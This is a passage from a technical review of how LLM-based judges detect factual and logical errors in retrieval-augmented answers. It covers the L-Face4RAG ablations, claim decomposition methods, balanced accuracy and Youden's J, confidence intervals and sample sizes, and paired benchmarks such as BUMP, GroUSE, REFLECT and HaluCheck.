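GPT-4 then checks the facts by listing the pieces of information in the segment and comparing each with the corresponding part of the reference. The segment passes only if every piece matches. Here the list might contain the drop in soot, the filters and the bridge closure, all of which are in the reference. If GPT-4 also listed the causal claim, it could reject the segment at this stage.

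Otherwise, the error should come out in the logic check, for which GPT-4 follows these steps:

1. Find the part of the reference that is relevant to the segment.
2. In both texts, identify the words that express a logical connection and the parts of the sentence that they connect.
3. Decide what kind of connection each one is, such as a cause or a condition.
4. Give each part its role, such as cause or effect, and assemble the logical structure of the whole.
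5. Compare the two structures.

In the segment, the filters cause the drop in soot. In the reference, the drop comes after the filters, and the clause about the bridge offers another possible reason for it. The structures differ, so the segment fails. L-Face4RAG accepts an answer only if every segment passes both checks.

L-Face4RAG rejects an answer if any segment fails, yet it accepted 96.2% of the correct answers. Using larger segments gives it fewer chances of a false alarm than checking a long list of atomic facts would. The written steps also matter a great deal.

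### Which part makes the difference

Xu and colleagues then changed one part of L-Face4RAG at a time and ran each version on the same synthetic answers. One version split the answers the way RAGAS does but kept both checks. Another kept L-Face4RAG's splitting but left out the logic check. The table shows the error types that the changes affected most, along with correct answers.

| | Full method | RAGAS's decomposition | No logic check |
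|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 96.2 | 91.6 | 97.5 |
| Entity inversion | 98.8 | 74.1 | 97.5 |
| Conflation | 76.2 | 41.3 | 66.7 |
| Overgeneralisation | 90.2 | 42.9 | 83.9 |
| Causal confusion | 92.9 | 32.1 | 35.7 |
| Confusion of conditions | 80.0 | 34.0 | 64.0 |
| False inclusion | 51.2 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| Other logical error | 90.7 | 44.2 | 65.1 |

Detecting causal confusion depends on both parts. The full method caught 26 of the 28 errors. It caught only 9 with RAGAS's decomposition, even with the logic check in place, and only 10 without the logic check, even with linked sentences kept together. The decomposition has to preserve the connection between sentences so that the logic check can examine it.

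RAGAS itself caught 14 of the 28, more than the version that combined its decomposition with L-Face4RAG's more thorough checks. But RAGAS also rejected 26.4% of correct answers, compared with 8.4% for the combined version. So it probably rejected some of the answers with false causes for the wrong reason, and these count as successes in the detection rate.

Detection of false inclusion follows the same pattern, falling from about half to about 30% with either change. For the other types in the table, changing the decomposition reduced detection more than removing the logic check did. Without the logic check but with sentences kept whole, L-Face4RAG's ordinary fact check still caught 83.9% of overgeneralisations and 64.0% of confused conditions. With RAGAS's decomposition, L-Face4RAG caught fewer than half of each.

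Xu and colleagues attribute the damage from RAGAS's decomposition to lost logical connections. This explains the causal errors well, but not the fall in entity inversion from 98.8% to 74.1%. In their example of entity inversion, a silkworm takes 25 to 32 days from hatching to making its cocoon and then spends 15 to 18 days as a pupa, and the wrong version swaps the two periods. The sentence has no false cause or condition that decomposition could remove. But if a decomposition produced a vague statement such as "this stage lasts 15 to 18 days", a judge could match it to the wrong stage in the reference. L-Face4RAG's rules about pronouns and sentence structure may both help prevent this. The experiment removed all three splitting rules at once, so it can't isolate the effect of keeping linked sentences together.

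A third version kept the splitting and both checks, but GPT-4 gave its verdicts without writing out its reasoning. This version caught 91.9% of wrong answers, almost the same as the full method's 92.2%, but it accepted only 51.3% of correct answers, compared with 96.2% for the full method. Writing out the reasoning therefore mainly prevented false alarms. If Xu and colleagues had reported only detection rates, this step would have appeared to make almost no difference.

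False inclusion remained hard to detect throughout. The logic check increased the number of errors caught from 12 to 21 out of 41, but nearly half still went undetected. The instructions for the check mention causes and conditions as examples of connections. "Such as" may look more like the start of a list than a logical connection, so GPT-4 may pass over it.

The logic check made much less difference on the 1,200 natural answers. It raised overall accuracy from 86.50% to 87.75%, a gain of 15 answers. It caught about 23 more wrong answers but also rejected about 8 more correct ones. A large gain was impossible because only about 31 of the natural answers had logical errors.

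Splitting mattered more for the natural answers. With RAGAS's decomposition, accuracy fell by 11 points to 76.75%, and about two thirds of the additional mistakes were correct answers that the evaluator now rejected. Catching the type of error that inspired the method is therefore only a small part of its practical benefit. On everyday answers, the main benefit would be that the evaluator rejects fewer correct answers, and most of that benefit would remain without the logic check.

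### The same group made the test and the remedy

Xu and colleagues chose the error types, built the test set and designed the evaluator that did best on it. The evaluator's logic check looks for causes and conditions, two of the relations they had asked GPT-4 to falsify when it wrote the errors. The evaluator also ran on GPT-4. The competing evaluators, by contrast, used prompts translated from English, and FActScore's had been written for biographies.

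Results on test sets made by other groups help estimate how much this matters. Xu and colleagues ran the evaluators on seven such sets in English, covering retrieval-augmented answers, summaries, dialogue and fact checking. L-Face4RAG had the highest average accuracy, 84.2%, followed by RefChecker at 78.4%. This 5.8-point lead was less than half as large as its leads on Xu and colleagues' own test sets, where it beat RefChecker by 14.9 points on synthetic answers and RAGAS, the closest competitor on natural answers, by 14.8 points.

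In the reported results, L-Face4RAG scored best on six of the seven sets, though it tied with RefChecker on RefChecker's own test set and with RAGAS on FRANK. FELM came first on DialFact, a set of dialogues. L-Face4RAG's largest lead over the next best evaluator was 15 points, on VitaminC, a set of factual claims with evidence. L-Face4RAG is clearly useful outside Face4RAG, but these results don't show how much the logic check contributes, because they give only one accuracy figure per set. The smaller lead may also be partly because the older evaluators work better with their original English prompts.

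The comparisons between versions of L-Face4RAG are less open to this objection. All the versions used the same model and judged the same answers, so any general advantage the test gives the method should be similar for each. The finding that detecting causal errors requires both a suitable decomposition and a logic check is therefore more reliable than the size of L-Face4RAG's lead. But the 92.9% detection rate may well be too high for false causes in general, because GPT-4 wrote the test's false causes to match a definition, and the evaluator checks for what that definition describes.

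### When splitting exposes a false cause

In *CREDENCE*, Tran, Mai and Le (2026) found that decomposition can also help detect false causes. Their method splits sentences into single claims and uses a program to check that each claim makes only one assertion and that no names or numbers have disappeared. They tested it on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence, using the language model Qwen3-8B to split the claims and a fine-tuned version of it to judge them. The judge's accuracy rose from 54.1% on whole claims to 79.9% on split claims.

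One of their examples is a pair of claims about APOE4, a gene variant, in neurons grown from stem cells. Both claims include two correct statements about its effects on proteins. The correct claim ends with APOE4 "delaying" the degeneration of certain neurons, and the wrong one with APOE4 "causing" it. The judge accepted both claims when it received each one whole. Tran and colleagues think that the evidence for the two correct statements outweighed the evidence against the third. After the split, the judge evaluated "APOE4 expression causes GABA degeneration" separately and rejected it.

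This doesn't contradict the results from Face4RAG, because the false cause was in a verb, "causing". That verb has a subject and an object, so it can become a complete claim, just as "The filters cut roadside soot by 30%" can. "Because" joins two claims that are already complete, and Tran and colleagues instruct the model in their prompt to split "A because B" into A and B.

They even use such a sentence in a proof about when a split can be complete: "Because the database crashed at 09:18 UTC, the website went offline." They split it into one claim about the crash and another about the website. The split is perfect by their measures because each claim makes a single assertion and the time is preserved. But if the crash didn't cause the website to go offline, both claims could still be true, and an evaluator that checked them separately would accept a false explanation.

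A decomposer that kept "because" would break their rule against more than one assertion per claim. The rule could affect their own tests considerably, since the word appears in 72% of the 100 sentences in SocialClaimSplit, one of their collections, but in only 1.2% of the Wikipedia sentences they use for comparison. The software has a setting for whether to split at "because", so a user who cares about causal claims may be able to change this.

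The improvement on SciFact also calls for some caution, because Tran and colleagues give two different rules for combining the verdicts on the parts. In one description the most common verdict wins, while in the other a single refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim. In the APOE4 example the judge supported two parts and refuted one, so it would still have accepted the wrong claim under the first rule and would have rejected it only under the second.

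That rule also makes an evaluator more likely to reject claims, which helps on a set where 124 of 188 claims are wrong. Rejecting every claim would give 66.0% accuracy, well above the 54.1% for whole claims. Tran and colleagues don't report how often the judge wrongly rejected correct claims before and after the split. They also note that only 12% of the claims join separate assertions with words such as "and", so separating those assertions can't by itself explain a gain of 25.8 points.

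In their other results, the effect of splitting varied with the data and the method. With FActScore's prompt, accuracy rose to 75.4% on SciFact but fell from 89.8% to 80.9% on FEVER, which has mostly simple claims, and from 69.1% to 49.4% on CovidFact, which has claims about Covid-19. CREDENCE's own prompt improved accuracy on FEVER and CovidFact, but only by 0.2 and 2.1 points. Tran and colleagues attribute FActScore's losses to too much splitting and to lost details, such as the "1,000" that one decomposition dropped from "1,000 years".

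An evaluator can split an answer and still check its causal claim if the decomposition states the causal link as a separate claim. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a model to do something close to this. The model first finds the part of a sentence that evidence could confirm or refute, and rewrites it so that it makes sense without the surrounding text. Next it identifies relations such as cause, time, comparison and membership. It then writes the separate claims, with instructions to preserve those relations. For the Arle answer, a good result would include "The filters caused roadside soot to fall by 30%", which a judge could find unsupported without a special logic check.

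Magomere and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on examples from a much larger one, then rewarded it for claims that were well written and led a separate judge to the right verdict. Across six test settings, the trained model produced an average of 8.14 claims per input, compared with 22.92 for the base model with FActScore's prompt. The judge's macro-F1 was 71.75% with the trained model's claims and 65.51% with FActScore's.

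Identifying relations was only one of several changes. Without the training, the new prompt gave a macro-F1 of about 69.2%, slightly below the 69.8% for VeriScore, an older prompt that doesn't identify relations. The results therefore support splitting less finely, but they don't show that preserving relations caused the improvement. "Membership" is close to the inclusion relation that L-Face4RAG often missed. But Magomere and colleagues don't break their results down by type of error, so we can't tell whether their decomposer would help with a misplaced "such as".

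## How much a score for one error type can show

L-Face4RAG's detection rate for causal confusion is 92.86%, but this rate is based on only 28 answers. How much it shows also depends on how often the evaluator rejects answers that contain no error.

### From detection rate to net detection

Suppose a test set has n negative samples of one error type and the evaluator rejects r of them. It also has n₀ positive samples, of which the evaluator rejects r₀. Four scores follow from these counts:

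- detection rate: d = r / n
- false-alarm rate: f = r₀ / n₀
- balanced accuracy: (d + 1 − f) / 2
- detection rate minus false-alarm rate: J = d − f

Statisticians call the last one Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate. Balanced accuracy is the same measure on another scale, (J + 1) / 2.

When run on GPT-4, FActScore caught 60.71% of the causal confusion errors but rejected 66.5% of the correct answers. Its J for this error type is therefore −5.8 percentage points, and its balanced accuracy is 47.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

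Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a practical reason to care about J. If a share x of a system's answers is wrong, the evaluator will on average reject a share

y = d·x + f·(1 − x)

If the true error rates of two systems differ by Δx, their reported rates will differ by (d − f)·Δx, so J is the fraction of the true difference that appears in the reported rates. Suppose one system gives false causes in 10 more answers per 100 than another, and neither makes any other errors. RAGAS has a J of 23.6 points for causal confusion, so it would report a gap of about 2.4 points. FActScore would report a gap of about half a point in favour of the worse system.

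This calculation assumes that d and f are the same for both systems. Collot and colleagues warn that a judge may favour answers from models related to it, which would break the assumption. The assumption would also fail if the systems made different kinds of error.

J also has a weakness when applied to one error type, because its false-alarm rate comes from all the positive samples. If few of them contain a causal claim, an evaluator that rejects every causal claim will have a high J for causal confusion. A fairer false-alarm rate for this type would come from correct answers that also state causes.

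### Accuracy and F1 can reverse a ranking

Many papers report accuracy or F1 instead, and both depend on the share of negative samples. In the synthetic part of Face4RAG, about 70% of the samples are negative. The table compares two of its evaluators with a rule that rejects every answer. The F1 and balanced accuracy figures are recalculated from the published percentages, with all error types combined.

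| | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every answer | 69.7% | 0.82 | 50.0% |
| FActScore | 71.8% | 0.81 | 61.0% |
| FELM | 68.1% | 0.74 | 70.8% |

FActScore beats FELM on accuracy and F1, but FELM is well ahead on balanced accuracy because it accepts more than three quarters of the correct answers, while FActScore accepts only a third. The rule that rejects everything has the highest F1 because F1 ignores correct answers that the evaluator accepts.

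Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three judges to find out how often the score used to choose matters. The best judge was the one that most often ranked pairs of models correctly. Choosing by balanced accuracy found it 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. They drew the judges' detection and false-alarm rates at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing. Real judges are rarely that bad, so balanced accuracy's advantage may be smaller among them.

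Balanced accuracy gives missed errors and false alarms equal weight. Someone who screens medical answers may prefer an evaluator that misses fewer errors even if its J is lower, so they would need to see d and f separately.

### The number of answers behind each rate

Xu and colleagues don't report how many answers they have of each type, but the counts can be worked out from their percentages. Every rate for causal confusion must be a whole number of answers divided by the same total. The published rates include 39.29%, 60.71% and 92.86%, which are 11, 17 and 26 out of 28, and no smaller total fits. The same reasoning gives 394 positive samples and the sizes in the table below, which add up to the published total of 1,299.

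These recalculated sizes also reproduce L-Face4RAG's overall accuracy. It judged 834 negative and 379 positive samples correctly, which gives the published figure of 93.38% of the set. The totals also match for five of the six other configurations that Xu and colleagues tested. The exception is RAGAS with GPT-4, for which the rates by type imply three more correct verdicts than the published total does.

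| Error type | Negative samples | Caught by L-Face4RAG | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 199 | 193 | 94–99% |
| Contradiction | 137 | 137 | 97–100% |
| Entity inversion | 162 | 160 | 96–100% |
| Conflation | 63 | 48 | 64–85% |
| Conceptual substitution | 70 | 69 | 92–100% |
| Overgeneralisation | 112 | 101 | 83–94% |
| Causal confusion | 28 | 26 | 77–98% |
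| Confusion of conditions | 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| False inclusion | 41 | 21 | 36–66% |
| Other logical error | 43 | 39 | 78–96% |

The intervals show which underlying detection rates are reasonably compatible with each result. They use a formula named after the statistician Edwin Wilson. For an observed rate p in n answers, and with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

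For causal confusion, p is 26/28 and z²/n is 0.137. The interval is centred on 87.7% and extends 10.3 points on either side, from about 77% to 98%. Its centre is lower than the observed 92.9% because the formula pulls extreme results towards 50%, especially in small samples.

The more common formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), would give 83% to 102%, but a score can't exceed 100%. For contradiction, where L-Face4RAG caught every error, it would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that 137 answers leave no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated data with known true values. Even with 100 samples, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson's formula or a simple Bayesian method.

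Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached the same conclusion about Wilson's formula in simulations with 15 to 100 samples. At these sizes, Arawjo advises against the bootstrap, which measures how much a result varies across new samples drawn repeatedly from the data, because its intervals were usually too narrow. Neither set of recommendations seems to be widely followed, since Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

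Pooling all 905 negative samples would give a much narrower interval for L-Face4RAG, from 90% to 94%. But that interval would apply to a mix of error types in whatever proportions the test-makers happened to produce. Bowyer and colleagues argue that parts of a benchmark that test different things should be treated separately, even though each part is then small.

### What the small samples can and can't settle

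RAGAS caught 14 of the 28 causal confusions, which gives an interval of about 33% to 67%. It doesn't overlap with L-Face4RAG's interval of 77% to 98%, so L-Face4RAG's higher detection rate is very unlikely to be due to chance.

McNemar's test is a stronger check because it uses the fact that both evaluators judged the same answers. It looks only at the answers on which they disagree and tests whether those disagreements are too lopsided to be chance. The published percentages don't show which answers each evaluator caught, but they limit the possibilities. L-Face4RAG missed only two. If RAGAS missed those as well, L-Face4RAG was right in all 12 disagreements. If RAGAS caught both, L-Face4RAG was right in 14 disagreements and wrong in 2. With mid-p, the version of the test that Arawjo recommends for small samples, the p-value is about 0.0002 in the first case and 0.002 in the second, so the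 conclusion holds in both.

Xu and colleagues describe L-Face4RAG as "slightly worse" than RAGAS on false inclusion, where it caught 21 of the 41 errors and RAGAS caught 22. But RAGAS also rejected far more correct answers, so L-Face4RAG has a clearly higher J, at 47.4 points compared with 27.3.

FActScore's negative J for causal confusion is also uncertain. Combining the Wilson intervals for its detection and false-alarm rates gives a range from about −25 to +11 points. FActScore may be somewhat better than guessing on this error type or considerably worse, but the range excludes good performance.

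Comparisons between types are similarly limited. L-Face4RAG detected 92.9% of causal confusion errors, 90.2% of overgeneralisation errors and 80.0% of confusion of conditions errors, but the samples are too small to show which type is hardest for it to detect. They do show that false inclusion is harder than causal confusion, because the upper limit of the detection rate for false inclusion is below the lower limit for causal confusion.

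All these intervals account only for chance in which answers ended up in the set. They are valid only if the labels are right and future errors come from the same prompts and the same model. An interval of 77% to 98% therefore does not apply to false causes that GPT-4 did not write.

### How many samples would be enough

Suppose a test-maker wants to distinguish an evaluator that catches 80% of false causes from one that catches 90%. The usual aim is an 80% chance of finding a real difference, with a 5% risk of announcing one that doesn't exist. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for two systems tested on the same items:

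n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · v / (p₁ − p₂)²

v = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates, and ρ is the correlation between the evaluators' verdicts. If the evaluators tend to miss the same answers, ρ is high and fewer samples are enough.

For evaluators that catch 80% and 90% of the errors, v is 0.25 − 0.24ρ. The test needs about 196 negative samples of the type if the verdicts are uncorrelated, and about 102 if the correlation is 0.5. The correlation can be at most 0.67, when the better evaluator catches everything the other one catches, and the test then needs about 71.

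In Face4RAG, only hallucination has at least 196 samples. If the evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.5, contradiction, entity inversion and overgeneralisation would also have enough samples. Causal confusion would have far too few even in the best case. With 28 samples and uncorrelated verdicts, a test could reliably distinguish an evaluator that catches half of the errors only from one that catches about 83% or more.

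Comparing one evaluator's scores on two error types usually takes more samples. The answers containing contradictions are different from those containing false causes, so the evaluator's verdicts on the two sets may be only weakly correlated. Detecting the difference between a 90% catch rate on one type and 80% on the other would take about 196 answers of each.

Testing several types also makes a lucky result more likely. If two evaluators are equally good on all ten types tested, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one comparison will look significant at the 5% level. A simple remedy is to require a p-value below 0.005 for each type instead of 0.05. This raises the required number by about 70%, from 102 to roughly 173 with a correlation of 0.5. Kotawala applied the same kind of correction to 40 comparisons of language models on a public leaderboard. Before the correction, 11 of them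 had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size, and afterwards 14 did.

The formula also assumes that the samples are independent. Xu and colleagues rewrote each seed answer for every error type, with three levels of difficulty for hallucination. If a reference is confusing, the evaluator may misjudge every version of that answer. For such groups, Kotawala multiplies the required number of samples by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the average group size and c is the correlation within a group. If Face4RAG's hallucinations came in groups of three with a correlation of 0.2, the 199 samples would count as only about 142 independent ones. Grouping matters less for the individual scores of error types with one version per seed, but it complicates comparisons between types.

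### BUMP, a test made of pairs

The shared seeds can also help, because each wrong answer has a correct version to compare it with. *BUMP* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2022) is a test set built on this idea. It contains 889 pairs of news summaries, each consisting of a reference summary and a version in which a person introduced one error by changing as little as possible.

For the typed part, they took 100 articles and asked crowdworkers to make one edit of each of seven types. Six are intrinsic and extrinsic versions of FRANK's predicate, entity and circumstance errors. The wrong material in an intrinsic error comes from elsewhere in the article, while in an extrinsic error it doesn't appear there. The seventh is FRANK's coreference error. In the Arle answer, giving the buses the lorries' number would be an intrinsic entity error, and giving them a number from nowhere would be an extrinsic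 one. None of the seven types covers false causes or conditions.

Workers had to identify at least six of seven example errors correctly before they could take part. Even so, 16% of their edits were of a different type from the one requested, and Ma and colleagues relabelled them. One worker who had to insert a circumstance error changed the value of a drug seizure from $105 million to $250 million, which is an entity error. Another had to use a verb that was not in the article but chose "pummeled", which the article contained. After the corrections, each type had between 76 and 128 pairs, for a total of 693. Even the smallest group is nearly three times the size of Face4RAG's group of causal confusions.

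The other 196 pairs came from workers who could insert any error they liked. All but five of these errors fitted at least one of the seven types, but some were more subtle than those from workers restricted to the types. For an article about a vault robbery, a restricted worker changed the building's "communal elevator shaft" to a "communal staircase", while a worker with a free choice changed "communal" to "private". To notice the second error, an evaluator has to realise that an elevator used by several businesses isn't private. Of 12 evaluators, nine scored the original summary higher than the staircase version, but only four scored it higher than the "private" version.

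### Ranking a pair and classifying an answer

The evaluators in this test return a score instead of a verdict, with higher scores for more consistent summaries. Ma and colleagues counted how often the wrong summary in a pair scored lower than its correct version. They also calculated the AUROC, which compares correct and wrong summaries across the whole set, even when they summarize different articles. The table shows results for the typed part.

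| Evaluator | Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 0.601 |
| CoCo | 90.8% | 0.564 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 0.715 |
| Q² | 65.7% | 0.642 |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 0.572 |

The two evaluators that ranked pairs best were poor at telling correct summaries from wrong ones in general. For example, suppose an evaluator gives three correct summaries scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and gives their wrong versions 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The evaluator ranks every pair correctly, but the wrong summary with 0.8 scores higher than two of the correct ones, and the AUROC is 0.67. With a threshold of 0.55, the evaluator would accept one of the three wrong summaries and reject one of the three correct ones, and no other threshold would give a higher balanced accuracy.

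BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary, given the article. A small error usually lowers this probability, so BARTScore ranks the pair correctly. But an unusual correct summary may be less probable than a conventional one with an error. If the scores of correct summaries and those with errors are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.601 means that an error lowers the score by only about 0.36 standard deviations on average, much less than scores differ between articles.

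Q² shows the opposite pattern. It generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers. It may do poorly on the ranking test because, in some pairs, none of its questions concerned the altered words, so both versions scored the same. A tie counts as a failure in the ranking test but as half a success in the AUROC. So a ranking score below 50%, such as FactCC's 48.0% on the freely chosen errors, need not mean that an evaluator tends to score wrong summaries above correct ones.

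Faulty reference summaries may also have lowered the AUROC figures. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original summaries may contain errors. This has little effect on the ranking test, because the edited version still has one more error than the original. But the AUROC calculation counts a faulty original as correct, so an evaluator that rightly scores it low gets a lower AUROC.

The scores also differed by error type. QAFactEval had the highest AUROC overall, but its AUROC ranged from 0.784 for extrinsic entity errors to 0.582 for coreference errors. Most evaluators detected intrinsic errors less well than extrinsic ones, probably because the wrong words in an intrinsic error appear in the article.

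Which of the two tests is more relevant depends on the evaluator's job. If a system writes several answers to one question and an evaluator picks the best, the evaluator only needs to rank them correctly. An evaluator that screens single answers has no correct version for comparison and has to apply one threshold to all of them. BARTScore might rank answers well but screen them badly.

Pairs are useful for testing yes-or-no evaluators too. An evaluator may reject only the wrong answer in a pair, reject only the correct one, or give both the same verdict. Let s be the share of pairs in which it rejects only the wrong answer, w the share in which it rejects only the correct one, and b the share in which it rejects both. Its detection rate is then s + b and its false-alarm rate is w + b, so

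J = (s + b) − (w + b) = s − w

A pair adds nothing to J when the evaluator gives both answers the same verdict. If an evaluator always rejects the sentence about roadside soot in Arle, with or without the false cause, it gains one detection and one false alarm, and J remains at zero. This false-alarm rate comes from correct answers with the same subject, length and style as the wrong ones, unlike a rate taken from all positive samples. Xu and colleagues made the errors in Face4RAG from seed answers, so anyone who can match the versions in the released data could use it to score evaluators this way.

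## What judges built on recent language models miss

In 2024, Xu and colleagues tested four existing evaluators, all running on GPT-4 or older models, on Face4RAG. The evaluators caught nearly every contradiction but only about half of the false causes. Language models have improved greatly since then, and newer test sets give some idea of how much judges have improved too, though mostly on other kinds of error.

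### Omissions, refusals and wrong citations

Face4RAG does not cover answers that leave something out, refuse without reason or cite the wrong document. Muller, Loison and colleagues (2024) tested judges on these failures in *GroUSE*. They wrote 144 small tests in nine sets of 16. The tests in each set share one question but have slightly different references and answers. For each test, they decided in advance which scores a good judge should give on six measures. These include completeness and faithfulness, which requires every fact to match the documents and carry the right citation.

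Seven of the 16 test types contain good answers. In two of these, the reference includes absurd information and the answer repeats it. The judge should still give full marks for faithfulness, because it is checking whether the reference supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. The other nine contain failures such as irrelevant material, a missing fact, a false claim that the documents contain no answer, a missing citation or a distorted fact.

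GPT-4 gave acceptable scores 95.0% of the time, averaged over the six measures, close to the 96.2% for human annotators. Llama-3 70B, the best open model without extra training, reached 79.2%. Muller and colleagues also found that RAGAS, run with GPT-4, failed many of the tests. In one test, about the orbits of Pluto and Neptune, the documents supported every statement in the answer, but some statements were irrelevant to the question. RAGAS gave the answer 0.75 for faithfulness instead of 1.

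GPT-4's high score is weak evidence that it can detect the errors in Face4RAG's three families. Only one of the 16 test types contains a distorted fact, and it accounts for nine of the 144 tests. A judge that accepted all nine distortions but scored faithfulness correctly everywhere else would pass 93.8% of the tests on that measure, slightly more than GPT-4's 92.4%.

A judge whose scores correlate well with a stronger judge's can still fail many tests, although developers often use this correlation to check cheaper judges. Muller and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3 8B, on GPT-4's evaluations and compared it with Prometheus 2 7B, an open model trained for judging. For relevance, the two models' scores correlated with GPT-4's almost equally well, at 0.62 and 0.60. But the fine-tuned model passed 81.4% of the tests and Prometheus only 52.8%, partly because Prometheus disagreed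 with GPT-4 more often about the very best and very worst answers. Even the fine-tuned model passed only about half of the tests for faithfulness.

### Single errors in the work of research agents

A research agent is a language model that searches over many steps and then writes a long report with citations. The report is a retrieval-augmented answer, and the agent's record shows how it searched, what it found and what it concluded at each step. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put single errors into such records and reports and tested 14 judges on them.

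The REFLECT test set has 472 pairs, each with an original and an altered version. The error is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, in its use of tools such as search in 132, and in the final report in 200. Some of the 17 types of error are ordinary failures of factual consistency, such as an invented finding. Others, such as repeating a search that has already failed, have no equivalent in Face4RAG.

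A language model made each edit at a chosen place and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators then independently checked that the altered version contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major error. The original could have faults elsewhere, but both versions would share them, so they should not affect the comparison.

The table shows how often some of the judges scored the original higher than the altered version. Each judge scored whole records or reports, one at a time.

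| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% |

No judge exceeded 55% in any of the three areas. Equal scores count as failures, as they did in BUMP's ranking test, so a judge can fall below chance without favoring the wrong answers. Qwen3-32B was never right in 140 pairs, so it almost certainly gave both answers the same score in most of them.

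Ties are likely under this scoring method. The judge rates each record on four qualities from 1 to 5, and the score is the average. An error in one step of a long record doesn't change the score unless it lowers a rating by a full point. A judge could detect the error, treat it as minor and give both versions a 4.

The important measure in a paired test is the share of pairs that a judge gets right minus the share it gets backwards. Wang and colleagues report only the share it gets right. GPT-OSS-120B's 45.7% on reasoning would be a respectable result if all its failures were ties, but the judge would be useless if they were all reversals.

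The rating scheme itself could cause some reversals, because one of the four ratings rewards specific facts and numbers. In one altered record, the agent cites a Congressional Budget Office study in which over 60% of taxpayers got their marginal tax rate wrong by at least one bracket. None of the retrieved sources contains this finding. A judge that didn't check the sources could rate the altered record higher because it includes a precise figure from a respected institution.

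Accuracy varied greatly by type of error. GPT-5.4 got 10 of 11 pairs right (95% interval 62% to 98%) when the agent had chosen the wrong tool, but only 20 of 54 (25% to 50%) when the agent had made a claim that its sources did not support or had credited a claim to the wrong source. The samples are small, but the intervals don't overlap. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge of unsupported and misattributed claims, at 51.9%.

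### Smaller pieces and direct comparisons

Judges did better when they scored a single step of a record or a single passage of a report. On reasoning errors, GPT-5.4 rose from 37.1% to 55.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 24.1% to 55.4%. On reports, GPT-5.4 reached 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 56.9%. The 55% limit therefore applies only to judges that score whole texts.

Part of this gain would be hard to keep in everyday use. In the test, the judge scores the place where the error is. Outside the test, nobody knows where to look, so the judge would have to score every step and could raise a false alarm at each one. Judges were also better at noticing some errors when they had the whole text instead of smaller pieces, such as a report that drifted off topic or an agent that reflected only superficially on its results.

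In another setup, the judge received both versions at once and chose the better one. Wang and colleagues repeated each comparison with the order swapped, in case the judge favoured a position. Accuracy was highest when the judge compared the versions directly and wrote out its reasoning before choosing, but this was also more expensive. As with the pairs in BUMP, a judge that does well here may still be unable to screen single answers. Judges did worse when they had to pick the original from a group that included four to seven altered versions.

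Some of the edits are very hard to find without the sources. In one report, an edit changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different selenium compound. In another report, an edit swapped two citation markers and left the wording unchanged. A judge might catch the first error from general chemistry knowledge, but it could find the second only by checking what each source contains.

### How far a judge gets on what it already knows

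HaluCheck, the test set from *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tests judges without giving them any reference. Its nearly 43,000 pairs of correct and altered samples, in Chinese and English, include encyclopaedia passages, answers to factual questions, and records of agents using tools. For the passages and answers, the prompt tells the judge to compare the text with "real-world historical, scientific, or logical facts", so the judge has to decide whether the text is true rather than whether a given document supports it.

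The researchers tested 14 models on a smaller, balanced selection. A judge could answer "uncertain" for half a point, so a judge that always did so would score 50%.

| Judge | Chinese text | English text | Chinese agent records | English agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 84.9% | 64.6% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.6% | 81.5% | 50.6% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 50.5% | 72.4% |
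| GPT-5 mini | 63.4% | 65.3% | 50.9% | 70.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.6% | 72.1% | 50.0% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.8% | 53.8% | 54.9% | 66.6% |

The half point affects the ranking. GPT-5 mini answered "uncertain" for 55.6% of the English texts. When it gave a definite answer, it was right about 84% of the time, compared with about 75% for GPT-5.4, which answered "uncertain" far less often. GPT-5 mini may have given definite answers on the easier texts, but its low score is mostly due to how often it answered "uncertain".

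The text part of HaluCheck works like an answer-only baseline, where the judge sees no references. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified about 80% of the Chinese samples and 77% of the English ones correctly, not counting the half points for "uncertain". So if someone built a retrieval test by altering well-known facts from Wikipedia, a judge could pass most of it without reading the references.

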